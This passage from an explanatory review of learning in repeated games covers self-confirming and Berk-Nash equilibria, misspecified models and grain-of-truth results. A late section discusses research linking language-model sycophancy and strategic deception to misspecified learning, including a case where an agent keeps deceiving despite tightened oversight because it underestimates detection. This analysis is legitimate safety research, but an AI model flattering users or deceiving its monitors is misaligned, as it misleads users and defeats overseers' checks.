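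Now suppose A is sure the arbitrator would rule for B, while B is sure the arbitrator would rule for A. They can't both be right. But both continue and receive the 1 they expected, so the arbitrator never rules and neither firm discovers that they disagree. Whatever p is, at least one of them would average 1.5 or more by ending the venture.

The example depends on the arbitrator not knowing whom to blame. An arbitrator who could see which firm ended the venture might have a policy of always ruling against that firm. Each firm could then correctly expect to lose if it ended the venture, and continuing would be a Nash equilibrium.

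Knowing what the arbitrator wants may also resolve the disagreement. Dekel and colleagues also require players to use what they know of each other's payoffs when predicting off-path behaviour. If both firms know that the arbitrator prefers to rule for B whoever ended the venture, B will end it. If they know instead that the arbitrator wants to rule against the firm responsible, the disagreement can persist, because each firm may think it would be blamed.

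A player can sometimes predict how others will play from what they have had the chance to learn. In an example from Fudenberg and Kamada, player 1 can stay out for a payoff of 0, or enter and receive whatever player 2 wins or loses against player 3, plus 0.1. Players 2 and 3 play matching pennies, a guessing game that is even when both play well. If they play only when player 1 enters, they may have had no practice, and player 1 can reasonably fear that player 2 would lose. If they play every round whether or not player 1 enters, and see the results, player 1 should expect them to have settled into even play, so it should enter even though it has never seen a round.

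### When the two concepts coincide

If everyone moves once, at the same time, and then sees what the others did, no one's behaviour is off-path, so self-confirming and Nash equilibria are the same. In games with several steps, Fudenberg and Levine list four ways in which a self-confirming outcome can fail to be a Nash outcome:

- Two players disagree about a third, as the firms do about the arbitrator.
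- A player believes that the off-path responses of several opponents are correlated.
- Different agents in the same role hold different beliefs.
- Players have to learn the odds of chance events from play, and some of those events are off-path.

The first two can arise only with three or more players. A two-player game therefore has the same outcomes under both concepts if everyone knows the odds of chance events and all agents in a role share one belief. The strategies may still differ, as they do in the entry game.

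*Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium with heterogeneous beliefs* (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2018) uses an example about brokers to show why it matters whether agents share beliefs. Some brokers enter a market and find that buyers and sellers negotiate efficiently. Others stay out because they expect the negotiations to go badly. If each broker sees only her own deals, those who stay out never learn that they are wrong. If the brokers pooled their observations, those who stayed out would see that they should enter, without having to test the market themselves.

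With three or more players, the outcomes also coincide if players can always tell who deviated, all agents in a role share one belief, and nobody expects correlated responses. *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)*, a set of lecture slides on the 1993 paper, lists this as a main result. Theorem 4 of the original paper made a more general claim, replacing the requirement that players can tell who deviated with a weaker one called consistency, which rules out some conflicts between players' beliefs. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproves the theorem with a counterexample and proves a replacement that uses a stricter form of consistency. Every self-confirming equilibrium meets the stricter condition if players can tell who deviated, so the result for those games still holds. The correction matters for games like the joint venture, in which a player may see that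 something went wrong without knowing who caused it.

### Losses that players cannot see

Laboratory experiments suggest that errors about untried actions can cost players money. In the ultimatum game, a Proposer offers a Responder a share of a sum of money. If the Responder accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if the Responder refuses, neither gets anything. A Responder who cared only about money would take any positive offer. In experiments, Responders often refuse small offers, and Proposers tend to offer closer to half.

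Fudenberg and Levine measure how much each side loses compared with the best it could have done against the other side's actual behaviour. Responders who turn down money know how much they are giving up, but Proposers who offer more than necessary do not, because they never see how people would have answered a lower offer. In the experiments they analysed, the Proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times the Responders' knowing losses. Few participants had much reason to experiment, because they typically play only about ten rounds and it takes several trials to estimate how often people reject a particular offer.

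### Explanations that no amount of data can separate

A Proposer that could try every offer many times would learn exactly which ones a Responder refuses, but it might not learn why. The reason matters if the Responder's circumstances change. Motives or policies are unidentifiable when no amount of the available kind of data can distinguish them. Clifton uses a small model to show how unidentifiability can ruin a negotiation.

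The Proposer offers a share s of a pot worth 1, and the Responder regards any share below 0.4 as unfair. Accepting an unfair offer gives the Responder s − F, where F measures its dislike of being treated unfairly. Refusing gives it I, the future benefit it expects from a reputation for toughness. It therefore accepts an unfair offer only if s is greater than F + I. An observer can infer F + I from the Responder's past decisions, but not F or I separately.

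Clifton compares two explanations with the same sum:

| Main motive | F | I | Accepts offers above, with a reputation at stake | Accepts offers above, in a one-off game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of unfairness | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Reputation | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

However many games the Proposer watches the Responder play with other people, its posterior equals its prior, as with the log that fitted both a cooperator and a grim player. The Proposer must then make its own offer in a game that both sides know will not be repeated. The Responder has no reputation to build this time, so only F affects its answer.

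The Responder will accept an offer just above 0.15 under either explanation, which leaves the Proposer about 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 would leave the Proposer about 0.95, but the Responder will accept it only if reputation was its main motive. The Proposer therefore makes the lower offer if it assigns the reputation explanation a probability greater than 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. With a prior of 0.9, the lower offer has an expected value of 0.855, which is 0.005 more than the higher offer, so the Proposer chooses it. If the Responder in fact dislikes unfairness, it refuses and both get nothing. The Proposer would have made the same choice whether it had observed ten games or ten million. With a prior of 0.5, the lower offer would be worth only 0.475, and the Proposer would make the higher one.

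The entrant could fill the gap in its record with a bold move in the same setting, but this Proposer would need to watch the Responder in a different one. An offer of 0.1 in a one-off game would distinguish between the two explanations, since a Responder concerned about its reputation would accept it and one that objects to unfairness would not. Experimenters make ultimatum games anonymous partly for this reason, but the Responder still has to believe that nobody who could affect its reputation will learn of its answer. An auditor faces a similar difficulty when testing an AI system to find out how it behaves outside tests.

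Explanations whose predictions differ only slightly can be almost as hard to separate. If one predicts that a Responder refuses low offers 90% of the time and the other predicts 91%, an observer would typically need to see about five thousand such offers before one explanation became twenty times as likely as the other. Clifton uses the term weak identifiability for the broader problem, which arises because real agents never have unlimited data.

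### Why strategic settings make it worse

Anyone who infers motives from behaviour faces some version of this problem, because many combinations of goals and beliefs lead to the same choices. Clifton gives two reasons why the problem is worse when the observed agent is interacting with other agents.

One problem with adding agents is that it increases the number of possible explanations, so more of them are likely to fit the same record. The reputation explanation is already a claim about what the Responder thinks other people will do after it refuses, and each further agent adds more possibilities of this kind. Suppose every agent has one of three motives and holds one of three views about each of the others. With two agents, there are nine possible explanations of each one's behaviour. With five, there are 243, not counting their beliefs about one another's beliefs.

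The other is that agents may have reason to hide their motives. In Clifton's model, a Responder that cares mainly about reputation gets 0.05 from accepting an offer of 0.1, but expects 0.15 from refusing it. It refuses because it wants future Proposers to think it won't give in to unfair deals, and this works only if its refusal looks the same as that of a Responder who truly won't. Game theorists call it a pooling equilibrium when agents with different private motives all choose the same behaviour. The observer can't tell the motives apart from the data because one agent is deliberately imitating another, and that agent will keep doing so as long as it gains more from the imitation than it loses.

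## What happens when an agent cannot represent the other's true policy?

An agent has a misspecified model if the other agent's true policy is missing from its set of hypotheses. It can update correctly forever without reaching the truth, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. Its beliefs tend towards whichever wrong hypothesis best fits the behavior it observes, and its predictions may be poor even in situations it sees often.

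### An agent that meets tit-for-tat

Suppose A plays 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against B, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. B plays tit-for-tat, but A assumes that B cooperates with some fixed probability p in every round, whatever A does, and estimates p from B's moves.

A expects 3p points from cooperating in a round and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + p, so A defects whatever the value of p. A gets 5 points in the first round, because tit-for-tat opens by cooperating. B then copies A's defection in the other 99 rounds, which earn A 1 point each, for a total of 104. If A had always cooperated, it would have earned 300 points (or 302 with a defection in the last round).

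If A began by treating all values of p as equally likely, then after 100 rounds it estimates that B cooperates with probability 2/102, or about 2%. A is right to expect B to defect in the next round, but wrong to think that B would keep defecting if A started to cooperate.

So far A resembles the entrant that stays out of a market because it expects a fight. The entrant would have learned the truth by entering, but experiments don't help A. Suppose A cooperates at random in a tenth of the rounds:

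| A's previous move | How often B cooperates | A's best-fitting prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 100% | 10% |
| Defect | 0% | 10% |

A's data now show exactly how B responds to each move, but A's model has no parameter for this response. A can adjust only p, and since B cooperates in about a tenth of all rounds, its estimate settles at about 0.1. More exploration would raise the estimate without changing A's choice, because defection is best at every p. A even benefits from its experiments. When it cooperates once in a run of defections, it loses 1 point in that round and gains 4 extra points in the next, but it attributes the gain to chance.

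A could fix its model by adding one parameter, so that it estimated separately how likely B is to cooperate after A cooperates and after A defects. It would soon find that these probabilities were close to 1 and 0. A would also need to plan at least one round ahead, since defecting still gives a higher payoff within any single round. Pricing algorithms that leave competitors out of their models have a similar gap, and language models sometimes mistake tit-for-tat for constant defection.

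### How learning selects the best-fitting hypothesis

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a hypothesis fits. For each possible observation y, take the probability Q(y) that it really has and divide it by the probability Q_θ(y) that hypothesis θ gives it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

$$K(\theta) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}$$

It is zero if the hypothesis gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* shows why this measure governs Bayesian learning. After t observations, the odds between two hypotheses are approximately

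$$\frac{\Pr(\theta_1 \mid \text{data})}{\Pr(\theta_2 \mid \text{data})} \approx \frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)}\; e^{-t\,[K(\theta_1)-K(\theta_2)]}$$

Any lasting difference in divergence therefore eventually becomes decisive, and the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. The statistician Robert Berk proved this for misspecified models in 1966 (recounted in Esponda and Pouzo, 2026, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*).

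When B cooperates in a tenth of the rounds, A's divergence is smallest at p = 0.1, where it averages 0.325 per round. Tit-for-tat predicts every move with certainty, so its divergence is zero. If A's hypotheses had included tit-for-tat, with the same prior as p = 0.1, the moves A observed over 100 rounds would have put the odds at e^32.5, or more than a hundred trillion to one, in favour of tit-for-tat.

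Beliefs may never settle if two hypotheses fit equally well. In an example from Berk's paper, someone watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, that the probability of heads is 0.25 or 0.75. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75, and each tail divides them by three. A lead of five heads makes the observer 99.6% sure of 0.75, and a lead of five tails makes the observer equally sure of 0.25. The lead changes at random and will pass any size in both directions infinitely often, so the observer never stops switching between the two near-certainties. The same would happen to an agent that considered only these two probabilities for an opponent that cooperates half the time.

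### Berk-Nash equilibrium

An agent that acts also influences what it observes. Its policy determines which hypothesis fits best, and that hypothesis determines its policy. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined Berk-Nash equilibrium as a state in which the two are consistent:

1. Each agent's policy is a best response to its belief.
2. Each agent's belief gives positive probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence, where each action's divergence counts in proportion to how often the agent takes that action.

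Under mild conditions, every game has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, and if learning agents' behaviour settles down, it settles on one of these equilibria. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming if each agent's hypotheses include the truth. If, in addition, the data leave only one possible prediction for every action, including untried ones, it is also a Nash equilibrium. If the hypotheses exclude the truth, agents may be wrong even about what they observe regularly.

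An example adapted from Esponda and Pouzo shows how a wrong belief and the behaviour based on it can support each other. Apart from random noise, an agent's output is the sum of its skill and effort, multiplied by the quality of a partner's work. The agent's skill is 1, but the agent is certain it is 2. The partner's quality is 1, and effort e reduces the agent's payoff by e²/2. With correct beliefs, the agent would choose an effort of 1.

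Because the agent overrates its skill, it produces less than it expects and blames its partner. It then makes less effort, since effort seems less worthwhile with a poor partner. Its imagined skill becomes a larger share of the sum of skill and effort, so it lowers its estimate of the partner further. Effort and the estimate of the partner's quality both settle at about 0.618. Under its beliefs, the agent now expects to produce (2 + 0.618) × 0.618 = 1.618, and under the true values it produces (1 + 0.618) × 1 = 1.618, so its average output gives it no reason to doubt those beliefs. Even if its effort were fixed at 1 forever, its estimate of the partner would rise only to 0.667, below the true value of 1.

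The original theory doesn't quite cover tit-for-tat, because it assumes that each player treats the environment as unchanging, and it leaves out players' attempts to influence one another's later moves. In 2021, Esponda and Pouzo extended the theory to settings where an agent's action changes the situation it faces next. Zhu and Han (2026) build on such a framework in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*. Constant defection against tit-for-tat meets both conditions in this setting, since the hypothesis p = 0 fits the resulting data perfectly and makes defection optimal. But Zhu and Han's model has only one agent, so it treats tit-for-tat as part of the environment and does not cover two agents that are both learning.

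### Behaviour that never settles

Behaviour may also fail to settle. In an example from *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and its customers serve as the other agent. On average they buy 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist believes that sales equal *a* − *b* × price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. Matching average sales at both prices requires *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, which lie outside those ranges.

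If the monopolist always charges 2, its best fit is *a* = 40 and *b* = 3. It then expects to sell 10 units at the high price, for revenue of 100, so it switches to charging 10. If it always charges 10 and sells only 2 units, every best fit predicts revenue of at least 53 at the low price, so it switches back. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, it charges 10 in one period out of 36. Its best-fitting beliefs then predict revenue of about 66.7 at either price, although it actually earns 48 less when it charges 10 than when it charges 2.

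The monopolist reaches this ratio by changing its price as its beliefs change, not by randomising. The equilibrium describes only the long-run share of each price. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, prove that such shares converge for a learner that has two actions and maximises its immediate payoff, provided its hypotheses avoid certain coincidences. They also construct a case with three or more actions in which the shares never converge.

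In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) describe long-run behaviour without assuming that it converges. They call a set of actions self-justified if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the outcomes of play within the set. The Berk-Nash rationalizable actions are the largest such set. One way to find them is to start with every action and repeatedly remove those that are not optimal under any belief an agent could learn from the remaining actions, until no more can be removed. Esponda and Pouzo prove that this set contains every action that learning players take infinitely often.

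For the monopolist, neither price justifies itself alone, but the two together do, so both survive. In A's game against tit-for-tat, only defection survives, because cooperation is not optimal at any p and drops out immediately. Behaviour must converge to an action if it is the only survivor, but the concept predicts very little when most actions survive.

### When a wrong model earns more

An agent with a misspecified model can earn more than one with a correct model. The economics paper *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised 2025) studies a population whose members use different models and meet in pairs. Members can tell which model an opponent uses, and models spread according to the actual payoffs of their users. A correct model is stable if a small group of newcomers with a wrong model cannot earn more than those who use the correct one.

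He and Libgober find that the most successful invader has something like an "illusion of control", believing that its results depend only on its own actions. For example, suppose two firms sell at a price of 12 minus their total output and have no costs. If both have correct models, each produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one firm thinks its profit depends only on its own output, and has seen what each level of output earns after a well-informed rival adjusts. It finds that producing 6 units is most profitable, because the rival responds by producing only 3. The first firm then earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

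The firm's false belief works as a commitment to produce 6, which a firm with a correct model could not credibly make. If the rival produced 3, a firm with a correct model would prefer to produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. The rival knows this, so it would not expect that firm to stay at 6.

A firm whose fixed belief made it always produce 6 units would do equally well in this market. But if demand grew so that the price was 24 minus total output, the best commitment would be 12 units. The firm with the illusion of control could learn this from its profits, while the one with the fixed belief could not. He and Libgober identify conditions under which only a wrong model that still learns from data can beat the correct one.

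The advantage depends on whom the agent meets. If two firms both insisted on 6 units, the price would fall to zero. He and Libgober also show that a wrong model can lose to another model when it is rare but win when it is common, because its users form different beliefs when they meet one another. The advantage of commitment disappears without strategic opponents. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist*, study agents that each face a decision problem alone and fit their models to data from the previous generation. An agent that knows the truth can always choose the best action there, so an agent with a wrong model can do no better.

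### Using other agents' wrong models

An agent's misspecified model may also benefit or harm other people. Li and Oikonomou study an employer that pays an agent according to results, when the agent has wrong beliefs about how its actions affect those results. They show that even a slight misspecification can greatly reduce the employer's maximum earnings.

*Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026) examines whether a designer could exploit such errors. In its model, each agent sees only a noisy total of its neighbours' effects on it. Agents that mistake this total for a fixed background level still reach the Nash equilibrium, because each agent's best action depends only on the size of the total, which it estimates correctly. By contrast, assuming a fixed probability did harm against tit-for-tat because B's next move depended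 on A's.

Zhu and Han argue that agents who observe only some of their neighbours will not reach the Nash equilibrium. This seems to conflict with their learning rule, which lets each agent rescale what it observes until its average prediction is exact. An agent with an exact prediction would choose the same action as a fully informed one, so the agents would miss the equilibrium only if something prevented them from rescaling freely.

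Zhu and Han use "cognitive arbitrage" to mean distorting what agents observe in order to change how they act. If an agent overestimates the burden its neighbours place on it, it cuts back as though it had to pay a tax. In a simulation with twelve agents, each watching about three others, small distortions reduced the network's total cost. In this model, the distortions benefit an outside designer who wants to lower the total cost, and no agent profits at another's expense. But Zhu and Han also call agents' incorrect models of each other a vulnerability, and a designer with other aims could use the same method against the agents.

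### *Epistemic Traps* and language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use Berk-Nash rationalizability to explain why some faults of language models persist despite training, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Their model has a single agent that chooses responses, receives feedback such as ratings, and looks for the explanation that best fits the feedback within a limited set. The process that generates the feedback never changes.

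Xu and colleagues attribute sycophancy to biased feedback and to an agent's inability to distinguish approval from accuracy. Suppose users approve nine times in ten when the agent agrees with them, but only six times in ten when it corrects them, whatever the facts. An agent that treats approval as a measure of accuracy will conclude that agreeing is usually the accurate response. As it agrees more often, it collects more of this data. Xu and colleagues derive that the agent either settles into sycophancy or keeps alternating between two kinds of behaviour, depending on the rewards.

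They argue that strategic deception can persist even when it is risky. For example, suppose every hypothesis an agent can consider puts its chance of being caught at 1% or less. If an overseer adds checks that raise the true chance from 20% to 90%, the best-fitting hypothesis is still 1%, so deception looks just as attractive to the agent as before.

Xu and colleagues tested six models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They call these six model families, although the models come from four developers. One experiment covered sycophancy, hallucination (stating invented facts with confidence) and a short-sighted form of deception, and the other covered strategic deception. They mapped the models' behaviour in "phase diagrams" and report that these match the theory, with safe behaviour confined to narrow ranges of reward. They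 conclude that the results definitively rule out standard equilibrium models, in which agents understand their environment correctly.

Evidence about behaviour does not support so strong a conclusion. An agent that understood its raters perfectly would also flatter them if its only goal was approval and they rewarded flattery. Sycophancy therefore does not show that an agent's model is misspecified, much as a Responder's refusals do not show whether it dislikes unfairness or wants a reputation. To separate the explanations, researchers would also need to measure what the agent expects, for example by asking it how likely each response is to be accurate and to win approval. A match with the predicted diagrams somewhat supports the theory, but other theories may predict similar diagrams.

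The results also have little bearing on beliefs about an agent that adapts. In the theory, a deceptive system faces a fixed chance of detection. But a real overseer may tighten its checks after catching one deception, and the system may change its behaviour in response. Each side's data then depend on what the other has learned. Berk-Nash rationalizability can handle several players, but Xu and colleagues use the single-player version.

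One proposal, "Subjective Model Engineering", is to design the set of beliefs an agent can hold so that no learnable belief makes unsafe behaviour optimal. It defines a system as guaranteed safe only if all the system's rationalizable actions are safe. This standard is useful for a small model whose hypotheses the designer can list, but much harder to apply to a neural network, whose possible beliefs nobody can list. Removing a hypothesis also has a drawback if the hypothesis might be true. A system that cannot represent "the monitor has stopped working" might never try to deceive the monitor, but it could not report the fault either.

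### Can an agent that rules out the truth be rational?

One might object that an agent like A is not rational, because it began with an unreasonable assumption, even though it updated correctly from there. Tit-for-tat is a simple and well-known policy, and by giving it a probability of zero, A made sure that no evidence could ever change its mind.

The usual reply is that every agent with limited memory and computing power must leave something out. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy without randomness must specify a move for every possible sequence of the other player's past moves. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such sequences, so there are 2^1023 such policies, a 308-digit number and too many for any agent to check one by one. Esponda and Pouzo distinguish between agents whose models are wrong because of biases they don't notice and agents that deliberately simplify because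 the truth is too complex to represent.

An agent whose prior seems to cover every case may still never learn the truth, however much data it has. Esponda and Pouzo describe such priors, which span infinitely many possibilities but give no probability to hypotheses close enough to the truth in KL divergence.

As the reply shows, an agent has to rule some things out, but some choices of what to rule out are still unreasonable. A updated correctly, but whether its prior was reasonable depends on the situation. In a market with thousands of anonymous traders, a fixed probability would be a sensible simplification, because the traders could hardly react to one agent's moves. With one opponent who sees every move, A should expect a reaction, and allowing for one takes only a single extra parameter. If a programmer chose A's hypotheses, the unreasonable assumption was the programmer's, and A had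 no way to correct it.

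## Can all agents hold correct beliefs about each other at once?

Several agents can hold correct beliefs about each other at once, and in a Nash equilibrium they do by definition. Learning such beliefs is much harder, because an agent that improves its model of the others usually changes its own policy, and the others then need a new model of it. Tit-for-tat was easier to learn because it never changed and one extra parameter was enough to describe it.

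### When learning succeeds

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study Bayesian, payoff-maximising players who know their own payoffs and repeat a game forever. If each player's prior is compatible with the strategies the others use, everyone's predictions of future play eventually become accurate, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

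"Compatible" here means absolutely continuous. A player's belief is absolutely continuous if every event with a positive true probability also has a positive probability under the belief. An event can involve finitely many rounds, such as B defecting in round 3, or infinitely many, such as B alternating between its two moves forever.

A grain of truth is a stronger condition, which requires the player to give positive prior probability to the exact strategy the other player follows. This guarantees absolute continuity, because a player that gives the true strategy a probability of 0.01 must give every event at least a hundredth of its true probability.

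A belief can be absolutely continuous without a grain of truth. Suppose B flips a coin before the first round, then cooperates forever if it lands heads and defects forever if it lands tails. A believes B is either an unconditional cooperator, with probability 0.9, or an unconditional defector, with probability 0.1. Neither is B's strategy, but A gives positive probability to both ways play can go. After the first round, A predicts B perfectly.

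A small grain of truth is enough because it limits the total error. If a player gives the other player's true policy a prior probability of ε, the expected total of the player's prediction errors over the whole game, measured by KL divergence, is at most ln(1/ε). There is no limit if ε = 0, but if ε = 0.01 the limit is 4.6. Predicting fifty-fifty when the other player's move is certain adds 0.69 to the total, so on average a player can make that mistake in fewer than seven rounds, even if the game never ends.

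Learning can also succeed when absolute continuity fails. Suppose B cooperates in each round with a fixed probability of 0.3, and A starts with a uniform prior over all possible probabilities. A then assigns zero probability to a long-run cooperation rate of exactly 0.3, although that rate is certain. A's estimate still approaches 0.3, and its forecasts for the next round become accurate.

### Every learner misses some opponents

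A designer cannot meet the condition by giving every possible strategy some probability, because no learner can predict every opponent. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains why with an opponent built to defeat a given forecaster. In each round, the forecaster uses the history so far to predict whether the opponent will go left or right. The opponent goes left whenever the forecaster gives left a probability of one half or less, and otherwise goes right, so the forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round. Such an opponent can be built for any forecasting rule, Bayesian or not.

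Nachbar's main result is that the missing opponents may include the most important ones, other agents who are also learning and optimising, and not just strange ones that nobody would meet.

He supposes that each player has a set of "conventional" strategies, such as those simple enough for a short program. Players prefer a conventional strategy when it is among their best responses, but they are free to use others. A theory of learning would then need two properties:

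- **Prediction:** whichever conventional strategies the players use, each learns to predict how play will continue.
- **Optimisation:** each player has a conventional strategy that is a best response to its beliefs.

If both held, both players would choose conventional strategies and learn to predict each other, and their play would move towards a Nash equilibrium by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The two properties hold trivially if the conventional set contains only one Nash equilibrium, but that assumes the players have agreed before play. Nachbar therefore requires the sets to be neutral. They must not depend on the payoffs, and the same criteria must apply to both players and to all actions. If a strategy is conventional, a trivial variant of it must be too, such as one that plays tails wherever the original plays heads. Giving a player more actions must not shrink its set. For every conventional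 strategy that randomises, the set must also include a pure strategy (one that never randomises) that only uses moves the original might have made.

The contradiction is easiest to see in matching pennies. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

1. Suppose the matcher has a pure conventional strategy, s, that is a best response to its beliefs.
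2. The other player has a strategy, s′, that works out what s will do after each history and does the opposite. If they meet, the matcher loses 1 in every round.
3. Because the sets are neutral, at least one such s′ is conventional for the other player.
4. By the prediction property, a matcher that met s′ would come to foresee its moves. It would then expect to lose 1 in every later round by sticking to s, when it could average 0 by flipping a coin.
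5. So s was not a best response after all. If the matcher's belief makes s optimal, that belief must rule out s′ so firmly that the matcher could not learn to predict it.

The matcher can't avoid this problem by randomising. If a random strategy is a best response, so is every pure strategy it might select. Neutrality implies that at least one of those pure strategies is in the conventional set, so the same argument applies to it.

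Suppose each player believes that the other's move depends only on what happened in the previous round. Such a pure strategy specifies an opening move and a response to each of the four possible previous rounds, so there are 2^5 = 32 of them. To exploit this belief, a player needs to remember how the other responded the last time each of the four combinations came up, which may have been many rounds ago. Its best response therefore uses more memory than any of the 32 strategies it considered. If both players reason this way, each follows a policy that the other has ruled out. If they also consider strategies that remember two rounds, or ten, the best response needs an even longer memory. Even if they consider every strategy that a computer program can carry out, no program can carry out the best response to a belief that can predict all of them.

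The theorem covers two-player games with discounted payoffs in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any other, whatever the opponent does). In general it also requires the players to be sufficiently impatient, although in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some coordination games it holds for any level of patience. It does not apply to a Prisoner's Dilemma between very impatient players, who can defect without predicting anything. Nachbar claims only that caution and optimisation cannot rule out a failure of prediction, not that failure is certain or even likely. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the result, again by showing that no beliefs can meet all of a set of individually appealing conditions.

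### Matching pennies with private payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, drop the assumption that players are Bayesian and place no restriction on their priors. They assume instead that neither player knows the other's exact payoffs.

Suppose the matcher, A, wins 1 + x when both coins show heads, where x is a small number drawn at random before play starts. Its other payoffs are the usual ones. If A thinks B will show heads with probability q, it expects q(1 + x) − (1 − q) from heads and (1 − q) − q from tails. These are equal only if

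$$q = \frac{2}{4+x}.$$

For x = 0.1, A is indifferent only if q is exactly 0.4878… At any other value, one move is better, and a perfectly rational player that looks only one round ahead will choose it with certainty.

A can base its forecast of B only on the history, because B does not know x and cannot react to it. After ten rounds there are 4^10 possible histories, so A's forecast can take at most about a million values. For each forecast, A is indifferent at only one value of x. Since x comes from a continuous range, the probability that it equals one of these values is zero, and this remains true when all later rounds are included.

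So in every round A almost surely chooses either heads or tails with probability 1, and by the same reasoning so does B. If both predicted well, each would foresee the other's move. But if A shows heads because it expects heads from B, then B, expecting heads from A, shows tails, so at least one of them must predict badly.

The result is harder to prove for patient players, because they might follow complicated patterns that involve no randomness and are sometimes predictable. Foster and Young show that if both players predicted well, each would expect to earn almost nothing from then on, since one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. If either player strongly favoured one move, the other would foresee it and expect a clear profit, so both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row. Randomising again requires an exact tie between payoffs, which has probability zero.

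Foster and Young's theorem covers two-player games that are zero-sum apart from small random changes to the payoffs, and in which every equilibrium requires players to randomize over all their available actions. The players must be perfectly rational and learn only from observed actions, but they can have any level of patience as long as they discount future payoffs at least slightly. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other's behavior. Many predictions can still be accurate, but they are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", in the words of the published abstract. For games in general, with normally distributed changes to the payoffs, Foster and Young prove only that this failure has a positive probability.

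The theorem applies only to players that optimize perfectly. It would not cover a player that chose almost at random whenever two moves were nearly equal in value, though such a player would lose very little. Failing to predict also does little harm in this particular game, because a player that flips a fair coin instead of trying to predict loses almost nothing on average. An outside observer may still find regularities. If both players in ordinary matching pennies predict from the frequencies of each other's past moves, those frequencies settle at one half, even though neither player learns to predict the next move.

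None of these results stops one agent from learning about another whose policy is fixed and among the policies the first agent considers possible. The obstacles become relevant when the other agent learns too. Albrecht and colleagues consider equilibrium theory of limited use for many AI applications, partly because a designer controls only one of the agents and cares about that agent's payoff.

### Priors that contain their own best responses

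Nachbar's argument suggests that a solution would need a large set of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. The set of all computer programs does not meet this requirement. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extends it by letting programs consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves.

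A query to the oracle consists of a program and a probability p. The oracle answers yes if the program will output 1 with a probability greater than p, and no if the probability is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. This exception prevents a paradox. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A fixed answer of yes or no would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

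Programs with access to this oracle can compute every ordinary computable policy, as well as the best response to a prior over all the policies such programs can compute. Two agents that use these best responses can therefore each have a prior with a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the other's actual policy positive probability. In matching pennies, equilibrium requires each agent to be indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle's random answers break the tie.

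This does not contradict the earlier theorems. Nachbar's result implies that the set cannot be neutral, and it probably fails the condition about pure strategies, since the optimal policies rely on the oracle's randomness. Foster and Young's theorem applies to almost all payoffs in a continuous range, but the payoffs that a program can specify exactly are a negligible part of that range.

The solution assumes a reflective oracle, which no computer can fully reproduce. A program can approximate one with a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answers, but there is no general way to tell when it has reached them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) widens the construction so that the set of policies contains the best responses to every reasonable prior over it. In a known repeated game,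 the paper's agents approach a Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer's do. In an unknown environment, a Bayesian agent may explore too little to approach an equilibrium, so the convergence result is for agents that use Thompson sampling, which draw one hypothesis from their posterior, act on it for a while and then draw again.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), each agent treats itself as part of the world it predicts. It forecasts its own actions as well as its observations, so it can be uncertain about what it will do. If another agent may be running a similar algorithm, the agent's own choices are then evidence about what the other will choose. This can lead to cooperation that agents would not reach if they treated themselves as strictly separate from the world. The strongest results concern idealised agents that start from a prior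 over all computable worlds, so the results provide a standard for real systems but not a method for building them.

Agents that use reflective oracles must also share the same one, and more than one is possible. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it will output 1, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle is correct about this program whether it always answers yes or always answers no. Two robots in a corridor could each use a consistent oracle and still collide, because one oracle has everybody keep left and the other has everybody keep right.

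### Agents from different developers

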